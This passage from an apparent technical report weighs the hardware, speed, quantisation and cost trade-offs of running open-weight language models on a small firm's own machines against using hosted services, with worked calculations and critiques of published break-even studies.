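Memory bandwidth is how many gigabytes the processor can read from its memory in a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB a second. Some small desktop computers have one large pool of memory that the main processor and the graphics chip share. Nvidia's DGX Spark, for example, has 128 GB of this memory but reads only about 270 GB a second.

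At 4.8 bits per weight, a dense 32B model takes 19.2 GB of memory, and the processor reads all of it for each token. A 120B mixture-of-experts model with 5 billion active parameters takes 72 GB, but the processor reads only 3 GB of it per token.

| Model at 4.8 bits | Memory for weights | Read per token | Limit on a 32 GB card (1,800 GB/s) | Limit on a 128 GB shared-memory machine (270 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
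| Dense 32B | 19.2 GB | 19.2 GB | 94 tokens a second | 14 tokens a second |
| Mixture-of-experts 120B, 5B active | 72 GB | 3 GB | Does not fit | 90 tokens a second |

The slower machine can thus generate text with the larger model about as fast as the graphics card does with the smaller one. With a dense model, the same machine would be nearly seven times slower than the card. Mixture-of-experts models matter so much for organisations with modest hardware because they need a lot of memory but read little of it at a time, and large, slow memory costs less than large, fast memory.

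Long conversations lower the speed limit because the processor must read the cache as well as the weights. For a dense 32B model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, the cache takes up 0.26 MB per token, or 8.6 GB for 32,768 tokens. At that length, the limit on the graphics card falls from 94 to 65 tokens a second.

Real systems are usually slower than these limits, but speculative decoding can exceed them. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes a component for speculative decoding. The gain depends on how many predictions are right, which varies with the text.

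### Why reading long prompts is different

When a model reads a prompt, it already has all the tokens and can process many of them together. The processor reads a weight once and uses it for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so memory bandwidth matters much less and calculation speed becomes the limit.

Processing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A 27B dense model that reads 32,768 tokens needs about 2 × 27 billion × 32,768, or 1.8 quadrillion operations. Kvedaras and Rasymas measured 6.8 seconds for a model and prompt of this size, which implies about 260 trillion operations a second. They did not use software built for fast serving, so a well-tuned system might be faster. A processor running at a quarter of that speed would take about 27 seconds to produce the first word.

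A mixture-of-experts model with 5 billion active parameters also needs less than a fifth as many operations as the 27B model to read the same prompt. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reduces the work further by activating only 8 billion parameters while reading, compared with 16 billion while writing.

For offices, reading speed may matter more than writing speed. When an employee asks for a half-page summary of a 60-page contract, the model has to read tens of thousands of tokens but write only a few hundred. If several colleagues ask about the same contract, the software can save the cache from the first reading and reuse it, so the others avoid most of the wait.

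### Serving several people at once

Most of a processor's calculating power sits idle while it writes for one person. Batching puts that power to use. The software collects several requests and reads the weights once to produce a token for each of them. If W is the size of the weights, C the size of each conversation's cache, B the memory bandwidth and n the number of requests, the limit on total output of a dense model is:

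**total tokens per second = n × B ÷ (W + n × C)**

For the dense 32B model on the graphics card, with 4,096 tokens in each conversation, W is 19.2 GB and C is 1.07 GB. One user gets at most 89 tokens a second. Ten users get at most 60 each, or 600 in total, so total output rises almost sevenfold while each person's speed falls by only about a third.

The gain eventually stops because each new conversation adds to the cache that the processor must read, and with enough requests the calculations become the bottleneck. On a small machine, memory usually runs out first. Ten conversations of this length, plus the weights and a modest allowance for the software, fill the 32 GB card.

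Pan and colleagues list 200 tokens a second for a 32B model at 8 bits on the RTX 5090. A single user could get at most 56 tokens a second (1,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth ÷ 32 GB of weights), so the higher figure must be the total for several users whose requests are batched. But on the specification Pan and colleagues give, the weights leave no memory on the card for any user's conversation.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches. Suppose that each layer has 128 experts and the router picks 4 at random for each token. Ten requests would then need about 35 different experts in each layer, so the processor would have to read about 20 GB to produce ten tokens, compared with 3 GB for one. On the shared-memory machine, each person's limit would fall from 90 to about 14 tokens a second, and the total would rise only from 90 to about 140. Requests on similar subjects may share more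 experts, which would make the drop smaller. Even so, a test with one user will show a much higher speed than each person would get when ten people use the machine at once.

Fourteen tokens a second is still faster than most people read. But many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and at that speed, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would delay the answer by more than two minutes.

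### Memory for adapting a model

An organisation may want to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the organisation's own documents. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and takes much more memory than inference. The study guide *Parameter and Memory Math* counts 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for its current value, 2 for the gradient (the direction in which to change it) and 8 for two running averages that Adam, the usual training method, uses to set the size of each change. Aghayan, in *LLM Training Memory Visualizer*, also counts a more precise master copy of the weights, which adds 4 bytes per parameter if it uses 32-bit numbers. Training must also store the intermediate results of each layer, which grow with the length of the texts.

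Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. A layer might contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 16.8 million in total. LoRA adds two narrow tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and multiplies them to produce a correction to the large one. Together, the two narrow tables contain 131,072 weights, 0.8% as many as the large table. Gradients and running averages are needed only for the new weights, and the original ones can stay in 4-bit form.

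The table below assumes that LoRA trains 1% as many parameters as the model has, and that each trained parameter takes 16 bytes. It leaves out the cache and the intermediate results.

| Task | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, weights at 4.8 bits | 5 GB | 19 GB |
| LoRA, original weights at 4.8 bits | 6 GB | 24 GB |
| LoRA, original weights at 16 bits | 17 GB | 69 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 96 to 128 GB | 384 to 512 GB |

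A machine that can run a model comfortably can therefore often adapt it with LoRA, if the training texts are short enough. Fully fine-tuning a 32B model takes at least five 80 GB cards. Since fine-tuning is an occasional job, a small organisation could rent a larger machine for a day and then run the resulting model on its own machine. It would first have to check whether it is allowed to send its training documents to the rental company.

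### A machine for the example firm

The example firm's 10 million tokens a month are a light load. Over 20 eight-hour working days, they average 17 tokens a second, of which the model writes only 3 or 4. At 90 tokens a second, one machine could write the month's 2 million output tokens in just over six hours, or about 4% of the firm's working hours.

The size of the machine therefore depends on the peak of ten simultaneous requests. Suppose each request involves 8,192 tokens, enough for a document of about 6,000 words. hana555 suggests adding 10% of the weight memory plus 0.2 GB for the software's temporary storage, and using no more than 80% of the available memory. These are rough allowances for a program that people mostly run on personal computers, but they are a reasonable starting point.

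| Model at 4.8 bits | Weights | Ten caches | Temporary storage | Total | Memory needed, with 20% spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8B (Qwen3-8B) | 4.8 GB | 12.1 GB | 0.7 GB | 17.6 GB | 22 GB |
| Dense 32B | 19.2 GB | 21.5 GB | 2.1 GB | 42.8 GB | 53 GB |
| Dense 70B (Llama-3.3-70B) | 42.0 GB | 26.8 GB | 4.4 GB | 73.2 GB | 92 GB |
| Mixture-of-experts 120B, with a cache like Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's | 72.0 GB | 3.2 GB | 7.4 GB | 82.6 GB | 103 GB |

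A single 24 GB graphics card is enough for the 8B model. The 32B model fits on two 32 GB cards. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 would reduce the 32B model's memory requirement to 40 GB, so it would fit on one 48 GB card. *How much VRAM do you need for a local LLM?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), gives broadly similar advice. It recommends 32 GB for one person using a 32B model on long texts, and often 64 GB or more for a 70B model.

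The 120B model would only just fit on a shared-memory machine with 128 GB, because the operating system and other programs need part of that memory. hana555 assumes that about 75% is available on an Apple computer. The same share here would leave 96 GB, and the model would fill 86% of that. It would not fit if the downloaded file were 50% larger than the formula predicts, as with the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

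Either the two cards or the shared-memory machine could handle the firm's load. With ten people using the model at once, the speed limit per person is at least 44 tokens a second for the dense 32B model on the cards and about 12 for the 120B model on the shared-memory machine. But the average load is so low that ten people will seldom be waiting at once, and someone working alone would get about 90 tokens a second on either system. The firm could reasonably choose the shared-memory machine if the larger model gives better answers, or the cards if many staff use the model at the same time.

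Longer documents would change the result. If all ten requests used 32,768 tokens, the dense 32B model would need 86 GB for its caches alone, while the 120B model's caches would grow only to about 9 GB. A firm that often works with long contracts should therefore compare models' cache sizes as carefully as their parameter counts. The software could also queue some requests, and the only drawback would be a delay at the busiest moments.

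These calculations don't cover whether the model's answers are good enough for the firm's work. They also don't cover software support, and even a machine with plenty of memory is unsuitable if the chosen software can't run the model on its processor. Splitting a model across two cards adds delays because the cards must exchange data for every token. Searching the firm's own files or processing scanned pages takes additional memory. If the firm has only one machine and it breaks, all 40 staff lose the service until someone repairs it, unless the firm also has an account with a hosting company and its data rules allow it to use one.

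## Tests of affordable hardware and of the models that fit on it

A desktop that costs $4,000 to $6,000 can run a 27B model for one person at 11 to 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. When eight people use the same machine at once, each gets only 4 or 5 tokens a second. The models that fit on such machines suit many routine jobs, but they are probably further behind the best closed models than their benchmark scores indicate.

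### Measured speeds

The most useful tests for a small office come from StorageReview, a site that reviews hardware. It ran Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, at 4 bits on four desktops, first with one request and then with eight at once. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) compares the results. The table leaves out the fourth desktop, an MSI, because it performed almost exactly like the ASUS. The other rows come from separate tests of different models, so their speeds are not directly comparable. Empty cells mark missing information that a buyer should find out before buying.

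| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price in late 2026 | Model | One user, tokens a second | Several users, total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with AMD's Ryzen AI 7 350 laptop chip | 32 GB | | | Gemma 4 E4B (7.5B) | 7 | |
| MacBook Pro with M5 Max chip | 128 GB | | $6,699 | OpenAI's largest open model | Up to 79 | |
| Two Nvidia RTX 3090 consumer cards | 48 GB | | | Inkling 2 Mini (26B, 3B active) | About 200 | |
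| ASUS ProArt GR1X, shared memory | Up to 128 GB | | Under $6,000 | Qwen3.8-27B | 13.1 | 40.0 for eight |
| Dell Pro Precision GB10, shared memory | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | Under $6,000 | Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0 | 35.3 for eight |
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C with Intel's Arc Pro B70 workstation card | | 608 GB/s | $4,000 | Qwen3.8-27B | 19.8 | 35.4 for eight |
| Four linked GB10 desktops | 512 GB | 273 GB/s each | $24,000 to $31,600 | Qwen3.5-397B (17B active) | 37 | 94 for four |

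The rows from outside StorageReview are weaker evidence. A blog post, *Llama-bench on some consumer-grade AI hardware*, tested the AMD laptop chip with a prompt of only 512 tokens. The MacBook's speed is a maximum from Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of owning hardware. The speed of the two RTX 3090s is a round number from Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026). A user of Nvidia's developer forum tested the four linked desktops and posted the results as *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-int4-AutoRound*. The table's price for the four desktops is the price of one multiplied by four.

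The linked desktops are used in place of a much more expensive multi-GPU server. The eight-A100 server mentioned earlier, for example, has 640 GB of memory and costs roughly $15,000 a month.

The number of active parameters, those a model uses for each token, affects speed more than the age or price of the hardware. Two RTX 3090s, which are old gaming cards, generate text about ten times as fast with Inkling 2 Mini as the best StorageReview machine does with Qwen3.8-27B, because Inkling uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion. For the same reason, the four linked desktops run a 397B model faster than any of the single desktops runs a 27B one.

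The ordinary PC is usable for short jobs. It processed the test prompt at 291 tokens a second, so a document of 8,192 tokens would take at least 28 seconds before the first word of the answer appeared. A half-page reply of 300 tokens would then take another 45 seconds. That speed may suit one person drafting a few emails, but the PC could not serve an office.

### Why real machines fall short of the calculated limits

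Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives the size of the model's 4-bit version as about 17 GB. At that size, memory bandwidth limits a single user to 16 tokens a second on the Dell and 36 on the Intel card. StorageReview measured 11.0 and 19.8 tokens a second, which are 69% and 55% of those limits.

The shortfall is much larger with several users. Batching eight requests could raise total output almost eightfold if the conversations' caches are small, but output rose by a factor of 3.2 on the Dell and only 1.8 on the Corsair. Both tests used 8,192-token prompts, and reading eight of those leaves the processor less time to generate replies. StorageReview also used llama.cpp, a free program popular on personal computers. A program built for many simultaneous users, such as vLLM, might have done better.

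Each answer in the Dell test was 1,024 tokens long. At the measured speeds, one person would wait about a minute and a half for an answer, and eight people would each wait nearly four minutes. The Corsair is the best of these machines for one person, while the ASUS is slightly better for a team. The differences are small and should be treated with caution, because the machines ran different operating systems and StorageReview did not state the prompt length for the ASUS.

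At these speeds, a dense 27B model would be barely fast enough for the example firm. Its 2 million output tokens a month would take the Dell about 50 hours to generate, or 32% of working hours, compared with the 4% calculated earlier for a mixture-of-experts model at 90 tokens a second. Requests would often overlap at that level of use, and staff would notice the delay. The firm would do better with a mixture-of-experts model if one gives good enough answers.

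The linked desktops gave each of four simultaneous users about 23 tokens a second, but users waited 20 seconds for the first word when all four sent prompts of 16,384 tokens. The system costs at least $24,000, and the forum user concluded that it works best with two users at a time.

Software can matter as much as the processor. The bandwidth of Nvidia's RTX 5090 would in theory let it generate up to 106 tokens a second with Qwen3.8-27B, but Tom's Hardware found severe software bottlenecks in its tests of this card and other machines. Some of the programs in the test could not use the model's multi-token prediction, a built-in form of speculative decoding, within the memory available.

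Manufacturers' speed figures usually reflect the best case. AMD advertises up to 24.5 tokens a second for Qwen3.8-27B on its Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a shared-memory chip. That is almost twice what StorageReview measured on Nvidia's shared-memory machines, though multi-token prediction or a short prompt could account for much of the difference. According to Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026), an independent test by the review site ServeTheHome found that this 192 GB desktop, which has a newer AMD chip, only matched a fast machine with the older Max+ 395. It can hold larger models but doesn't run them any faster. It drew at most 198 watts and, at 41 to 42 decibels, was quiet enough for an office.

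### Prices and shortages

A shared-memory desktop with 128 GB could hold the 120B model considered for the example firm. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) checked prices in the makers' US stores on 28 November 2026. The most expensive machine cost more than twice as much as the cheapest.

| Machine | Chip | Memory | List price | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
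| GMKtec EVO-X2 | AMD Strix Halo | 128 GB | $3,500 | $27 |
| Beelink GTR9 Pro 495 | AMD Strix Halo | 128 GB | $4,799 | $37 |
| GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro | AMD Strix Halo | 192 GB | $6,799 | $35 |
| ASUS Ascent GX10 | Nvidia GB10 | 128 GB | $5,999 (sold out) | $47 |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | Nvidia RTX Spark | 128 GB | $6,000 | $47 |
| Dell Creator Edition | Nvidia RTX Spark | 128 GB | $7,590 | $59 |
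| Dell Pro Precision | Nvidia GB10 | 128 GB | $7,901 | $62 |

Storage explains some of the difference in price, since the EVO-X2 and the Ascent come with half as much as most of the others. But with equal storage, Microsoft's machine still costs $2,350 more than the EVO-X2. The extra money buys an Nvidia chip, which more AI software supports. A firm that only wants to run one common model may not need that wider support.

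Scarce components have made some machines more expensive and others hard to find. *Nvidia RTX Spark challenges Dell Pro Max 18 Plus* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the price of Dell's top AI laptop doubled in 14 months, to $18,600. Nvidia's own GB10 desktop, the DGX Spark, was very hard to find in October 2026, when Dell was selling a desktop with the same chip for $1,000 less (Clark, 2026, *Nvidia’s DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup*). By late November, the only 128 GB GB10 machine that Voltgrid News found in stock was Dell's.

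The price of one laptop is too little evidence to show how much prices have risen overall, and strong demand could raise them even without a shortage of parts. For a small buyer, a budget could be out of date within months. The research group Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025, but that figure is no longer reliable for planning a purchase.

Second-hand graphics cards are a cheaper way to start running models, but their prices also change. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, Bartlett (2026) reports correcting used prices in 23 articles after a reader spotted an outdated figure for the RTX 3090. The median price of a used RTX 3060 was $300 across 107 completed sales. A used card can be adequate for a trial, but an organisation that depends on one should keep a spare.

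### What quantisation does to the answers

Most of the speeds above are for 4-bit models, so a buyer also needs to know how much quality the models lose at that precision. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) matches each precision to a card size, although it carries affiliate links to some of the hardware. The last column below divides the bandwidth of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5000, a workstation card sold with 48 or 72 GB, by the size of the weights.

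| Precision of Qwen3.8-27B | Weights | Suggested card memory | Speed limit at 1,344 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 54 GB | 72 GB | 25 tokens a second |
| 8 bits | 27 GB | 48 GB | 50 tokens a second |
| 4 bits | 17 GB | 24 GB | 79 tokens a second |

Bartlett tested Bonsai 2, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the company PrismML compressed to below 4 bits per weight. Most of its weights take one of only three values, which shrinks the file to 7.2 GB, small enough for a 12 GB card. On an RTX 3090, it wrote 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. Bartlett also ran a routing test, which checks whether a model sends each request the right way. On one part of it, Bonsai 2 got 12 of 47 cases right, while the 4-bit version got 19.

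Although the sample was only 47 cases, chance is unlikely to explain the extra errors, because they were all in one field of the answer and the model got that field wrong in the same way every time. Heavy compression seems to have removed one ability and left the rest mostly intact. A firm might not notice such a fault in a casual trial. Even the 4-bit version scored only 40%.

Ellis (2026), the founder of a small software company, reports a similar problem from daily work in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. According to Ellis, the worst faults of local Qwen models are endless loops and invented facts, and both appear most often when users compress the models to fit a consumer card. This is one user's experience rather than a controlled test, but Ellis runs the models on a workstation card and gets real value from them.

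Files labelled "4-bit" can be quite different. A version made for the DGX Spark, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, takes up 20.8 GB instead of 17 GB because it mixes levels of precision to preserve quality. That is 6.2 bits per weight, compared with 5.0 for the usual version and 2.1 for Bonsai 2, so a score for one of these files is a poor guide to how the others would perform.

Neither Bartlett nor Ellis compared 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision under the same conditions. Three kinds of work need separate tests, because an average score could hide a loss in any of them. In a long text, small errors can add up over thousands of tokens. In a language other than English, the model has usually learned from less text, so a loss of accuracy may matter more. When a model uses tools, such as a calendar or a database, a single wrong character can make the request fail.

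An organisation can run this comparison itself on a rented card by giving the 4-bit and 8-bit versions the same 100 tasks from its own work, with the same software and settings, and counting the tasks that only one version gets right. Suppose there are ten such tasks. If the 8-bit version gets nine of them right, the extra memory is probably worth having, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. If it gets only six right, the result is no reason to pay for the extra memory.

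### How far small models trail the best

The leading open models don't fit on any of the single machines above. On the index that Raschka used to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo scored 337 and 323, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits per parameter its weights take about 550 GB, slightly more than four linked GB10 desktops can hold.

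The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that the lag on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, has averaged four months since January 2026. The difference in score was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for cybersecurity.

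Models that fit on one consumer card are further behind. Epoch AI's newest estimate, from August 2025, puts them 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that fits on one card at 4 bits with room for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, which was roughly 40 billion parameters for an RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to the best scores of these small models and another to the best scores overall, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

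| Benchmark | Best model for one consumer card, August 2025 | Best model overall, August 2025 | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 74% | 87% | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects) | 82% | 87% | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 53 | 69 | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena (users choose between two answers) | 1,382 | 1,461 | 12.4 months |

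For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, released in late July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's closed model o1 had scored 52 about eight months earlier. The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four that records what users prefer, but a 79-point difference there means that users would choose the stronger model only about 61% of the time.

If the lag has stayed the same, a model running on one consumer card in December 2026 should match the best closed models of December 2025 to June 2026. At least one practitioner expects slower progress than this extrapolation implies. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models, in roughly 18 months. Since the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, this would put single-card models nearly two years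 behind closed models. Osman may be using a stricter standard than benchmark scores.

A workstation card narrows the gap only if the owner uses its memory for a larger model. By Epoch's method, a 48 GB card could hold a model of about 70B parameters and a 72 GB card one of about 115B, if each serves one conversation at a time. Many owners will instead run the same 27B model at higher precision, with longer documents or more users. That would improve reliability and convenience, but not the capability of the underlying model.

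### Which office tasks suit a small model

Small models seem best suited to frequent, similar tasks whose results are easy to check. Dheeraj Pandey of DevRev told Gillin that many jobs in customer and employee self-service need only a smaller model. These include answering routine questions, such as how to return a product or book leave. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise predicts that open models will spread fastest in repetitive automation. Pandey is a vendor and the Interconnects claim is a forecast, but both claims are consistent with how small models fail. When requests follow a known form, a firm can test the model on a few hundred past examples to see how often it is right.

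Drafting letters and summarising documents are also reasonable tasks to try, provided that someone reads the result. The hardware may be the main limit when documents are long.

Small models are less dependable when they must complete many steps unsupervised. In a 20-step job that any error would spoil, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds 67% of the time, while one with 95% accuracy per step succeeds 36% of the time. A difference that hardly matters in a single answer can therefore make an automated assistant too unreliable to use. Ellis still does not trust a locally run Qwen model to work unsupervised, even on a workstation graphics card.

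Mozilla is more optimistic about long tasks, but its figures are for the best open models, which need far larger machines. It used data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures how long a software task a model can complete, in hours of human work. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, which puts open models about 4.4 months behind. Mozilla concludes that either kind is adequate for tasks under eight hours. However, METR usually counts a model as able to handle tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, and few offices would accept a 50% failure rate.

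### Why benchmark scores can mislead a buyer

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch warns that this is more likely with small open models. *How far behind are open models?* offers some evidence of this for open models in general, comparing results on nine public benchmarks with those on eight whose questions are secret. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The private tests may also cover harder skills, so tuning might not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a firm's own work is more like a private test than a public one.

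Inkling 2 Mini shows how this can affect a purchase. It is much faster than Qwen3.8-27B and beats it on most published coding benchmarks, so a buyer comparing speed and benchmark scores would choose it. But Botmonster Tech reports that it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work, because it read the code but did not edit any files. Similarly, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, finds closed models more robust and more useful in general than open models with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

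The tested model may also differ from the one the buyer runs. Epoch used 4-bit sizes to decide which models fit on a card, but its scores came from leaderboards and developers and may be for higher-precision versions. Epoch also allowed memory for only 8,000 tokens of text. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which Epoch estimates would increase the cache from about 6.6 to 15 GiB. On Epoch's assumptions, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would then fall from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. The card's best-scoring model might therefore not fit when used for the tasks where reasoning helps most.

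Old benchmarks can also make a gap look smaller than it is. SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models on sets of tests chosen for each period, scaling the best result in each to 100. On an earlier set, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. In December 2024, on a later set, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. When two models both get nearly everything right on a test, it can't show whether one is much better at harder work. This matters less to an office whose tasks are no harder than the test.

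## Cost models of local, rented and hosted use

The example firm can buy its 10 million tokens a month for about $36, whether the model is open-weight or closed. Running a model on its own $4,000 desktop would cost about $360 a month, two-thirds of it for staff time. The gap is this wide because the desktop would be nearly idle for most of the day. Studies that find self-hosting cheap usually assume the machine is busy for hours at a time.

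### How utilisation changes the cost of a token

The cost of running a model on one's own machine is:

**cost per million tokens = (hardware price ÷ months of use + monthly electricity + monthly staff cost) ÷ millions of tokens processed per month**

The costs inside the brackets hardly change with the amount of work, so the cost per token depends mainly on utilisation, the share of the machine's capacity that the organisation uses.

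In StorageReview's test of Qwen3.8-27B, the Corsair desktop generated a total of about 35 tokens a second for eight simultaneous users, or about 20 million tokens in a month of 160 working hours. If there are four input tokens for each output token, as in the example firm, the desktop can process about 100 million tokens a month.

Spread over three years, the $4,000 price comes to $111 a month. Electricity adds $7 if the machine draws 300 watts during working hours and power costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Staff time adds $240 if someone spends four hours a month on updates, user accounts and faults, at $60 an hour including overheads. The hours and the hourly rate are both assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

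| Tokens a month | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens without staff | Cost per million tokens with four staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | $118 | $358 |
| 10 million (example firm) | 10% | $11.80 | $35.80 |
| 50 million | 50% | $2.36 | $7.16 |
| 100 million | 100% | $1.18 | $3.58 |

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the same effect on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor that Microsoft's Azure cloud rented for $6.98 an hour. Patil sent requests to three open models at different rates, each with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, a million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request a second, $0.79 at ten and $0.31 at a hundred. Across all the models and settings, the cost per million output tokens ranged from $0.21 to $15.25.

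Even one request a second, sustained for a month, would produce 663 million output tokens, over 300 times as many as the example firm needs. If the firm rented an H100 around the clock at Azure's price, its 2 million output tokens would cost about $2,500 per million. This figure understates the cost, because Azure rents these processors in pairs and Patil assumed that another customer would pay for the second one.

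Running a machine near capacity also slows its responses. At the load where Llama 3.1 8B was cheapest, the slowest 1% of requests took more than seven seconds to return the first word. Keeping that wait under 0.3 seconds raised the cost from $0.31 to $0.37 per million tokens, and nearly doubled it for the largest model in the test. Office staff would not put up with long waits, so an office can't reach the lowest costs in such studies even if it has enough work.

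### Pan and colleagues' break-even times

Pan and colleagues reached a much more favourable result for small firms. They compared nine open models on purchased hardware with closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. For each pair, they calculated the break-even time, which is how long the buyer must use the hardware before it has cost less than the service:

**break-even time in months = hardware price ÷ (monthly bill for the service − monthly electricity)**

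The paper's text refers to 54 combinations with six closed models, but its tables contain 45 combinations with five. Claude-4 Opus was the most expensive of the five, so replacing it gave the shortest break-even times, while replacing GPT-5 gave the longest.

| Open models | Hardware | Capacity, tokens a month | Break-even against Claude-4 Opus | Break-even against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: EXAONE 4.0 32B, Qwen3-30B, Magistral Small (24B) | One RTX 5090, $2,000 | 95 to 127 million | 0.3 to 0.4 months | 2.3 to 3 months |
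| Medium: gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.5-Air (106B), Llama-3.3-70B | One or two A100s, $15,000 to $30,000 | 120 to 139 million | 2.3 to 4.3 months | 18 to 34 months |
| Large: Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5 (355B), Kimi-K2 (1T) | Four to sixteen A100s, $60,000 to $240,000 | 253 to 507 million | 4.3 to 8.7 months | 34 to 69 months |

The small models were only slightly lower in quality by the paper's measure. EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 2.7 percentage points below GPT-5 on average across four benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B has the shortest break-even time of the medium models, but it scored 28 points below GPT-5, although Pan and colleagues had said they would include only models within 20% of the best closed ones.

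They recommend small models to SMEs that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and say such firms can break even in 0.3 to 3 months, but their own figures don't support that break-even time. The calculation assumes that the machine runs at full speed throughout business hours, so EXAONE, at 200 tokens a second, produces 126.7 million tokens a month. It then compares the cost of the card with the cost of buying all those tokens from a service, about $897 a month at GPT-5's prices.

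A firm that uses 10 million tokens a month would have paid OpenAI $71 a month for GPT-5. At that level of use, the $2,000 card breaks even after 29 months if it draws power only while it is working, or after 36 months if it draws full power all day, as the paper assumes. Both are much longer than the published figure of 2.3 months.

The same problem affects the paper's advice for medium-sized firms, which it describes as using 10 to 50 million tokens a month. At 50 million a month, a $30,000 machine running gpt-oss-120B would take more than seven years to break even against GPT-5, compared with 31 months in the paper.

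The assumed mix of tokens also favours buying. Pan and colleagues assume two output tokens for each input token, and services charge several times more for output. Offices that summarise documents and ask questions about them use more input than output. With 8 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a month, GPT-5 would have cost $30 a month, so the card would take 67 months to pay for itself even if electricity were free.

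The hardware price covers only the graphics card. If the rest of the computer costs $1,500, the 29 months become 50. As calculated earlier, the buyer would also need a second card or a more compressed model.

The calculation also leaves out staff, although the paper lists personnel among the running costs of a local system. One hour of upkeep a month at $60 would use up most of the $71 saving. Pan and colleagues leave staffing and maintenance to future work, along with checking their estimates against real deployments. Their results are therefore most useful to an organisation that already has someone to run the machine and enough work to keep it busy all day.

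### What other studies find

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026), written for SMEs, measures speed and power use on three consumer cards. Electricity cost between $0.001 and $0.04 per million tokens for most kinds of work, and more for very long documents. The paper concludes that such cards can replace cloud services for most SME workloads and pay for themselves in under four months at "moderate" volume.

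The study's moderate volume is 30 million tokens a day, about 90 times what the example firm uses. At that volume, an RTX 5090 takes 292 days to pay for itself against GPT-5 nano, a cheap closed model that the study treats as comparable to the open models tested. The cheapest card takes 73 days. At 1 million tokens a day, the RTX 5090 takes 8,772 days, or 24 years. The example firm uses a third of that, so it would wait 72 years. Including the costs of staff and the rest of the computer, which the study leaves out, would lengthen these times.

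Large open models are also inefficient to run on a small group of processors, even when it is fully loaded. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 on H100s. A $350,000 machine with eight of them can serve about sixteen people at 17 tokens a second each, at a cost of $21 per million output tokens. With a cluster of 96, the cost per million falls to $0.26. On the small machine, the model's weights leave little memory for conversations, so it can batch only a few requests at a time. In the cluster, each processor holds a smaller part of the model and has room for many more conversations.

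This is an 80-fold difference before accounting for utilisation. A hosting company with many customers can therefore profitably sell access to a large open model for far less than a medium-sized firm would spend to run it.

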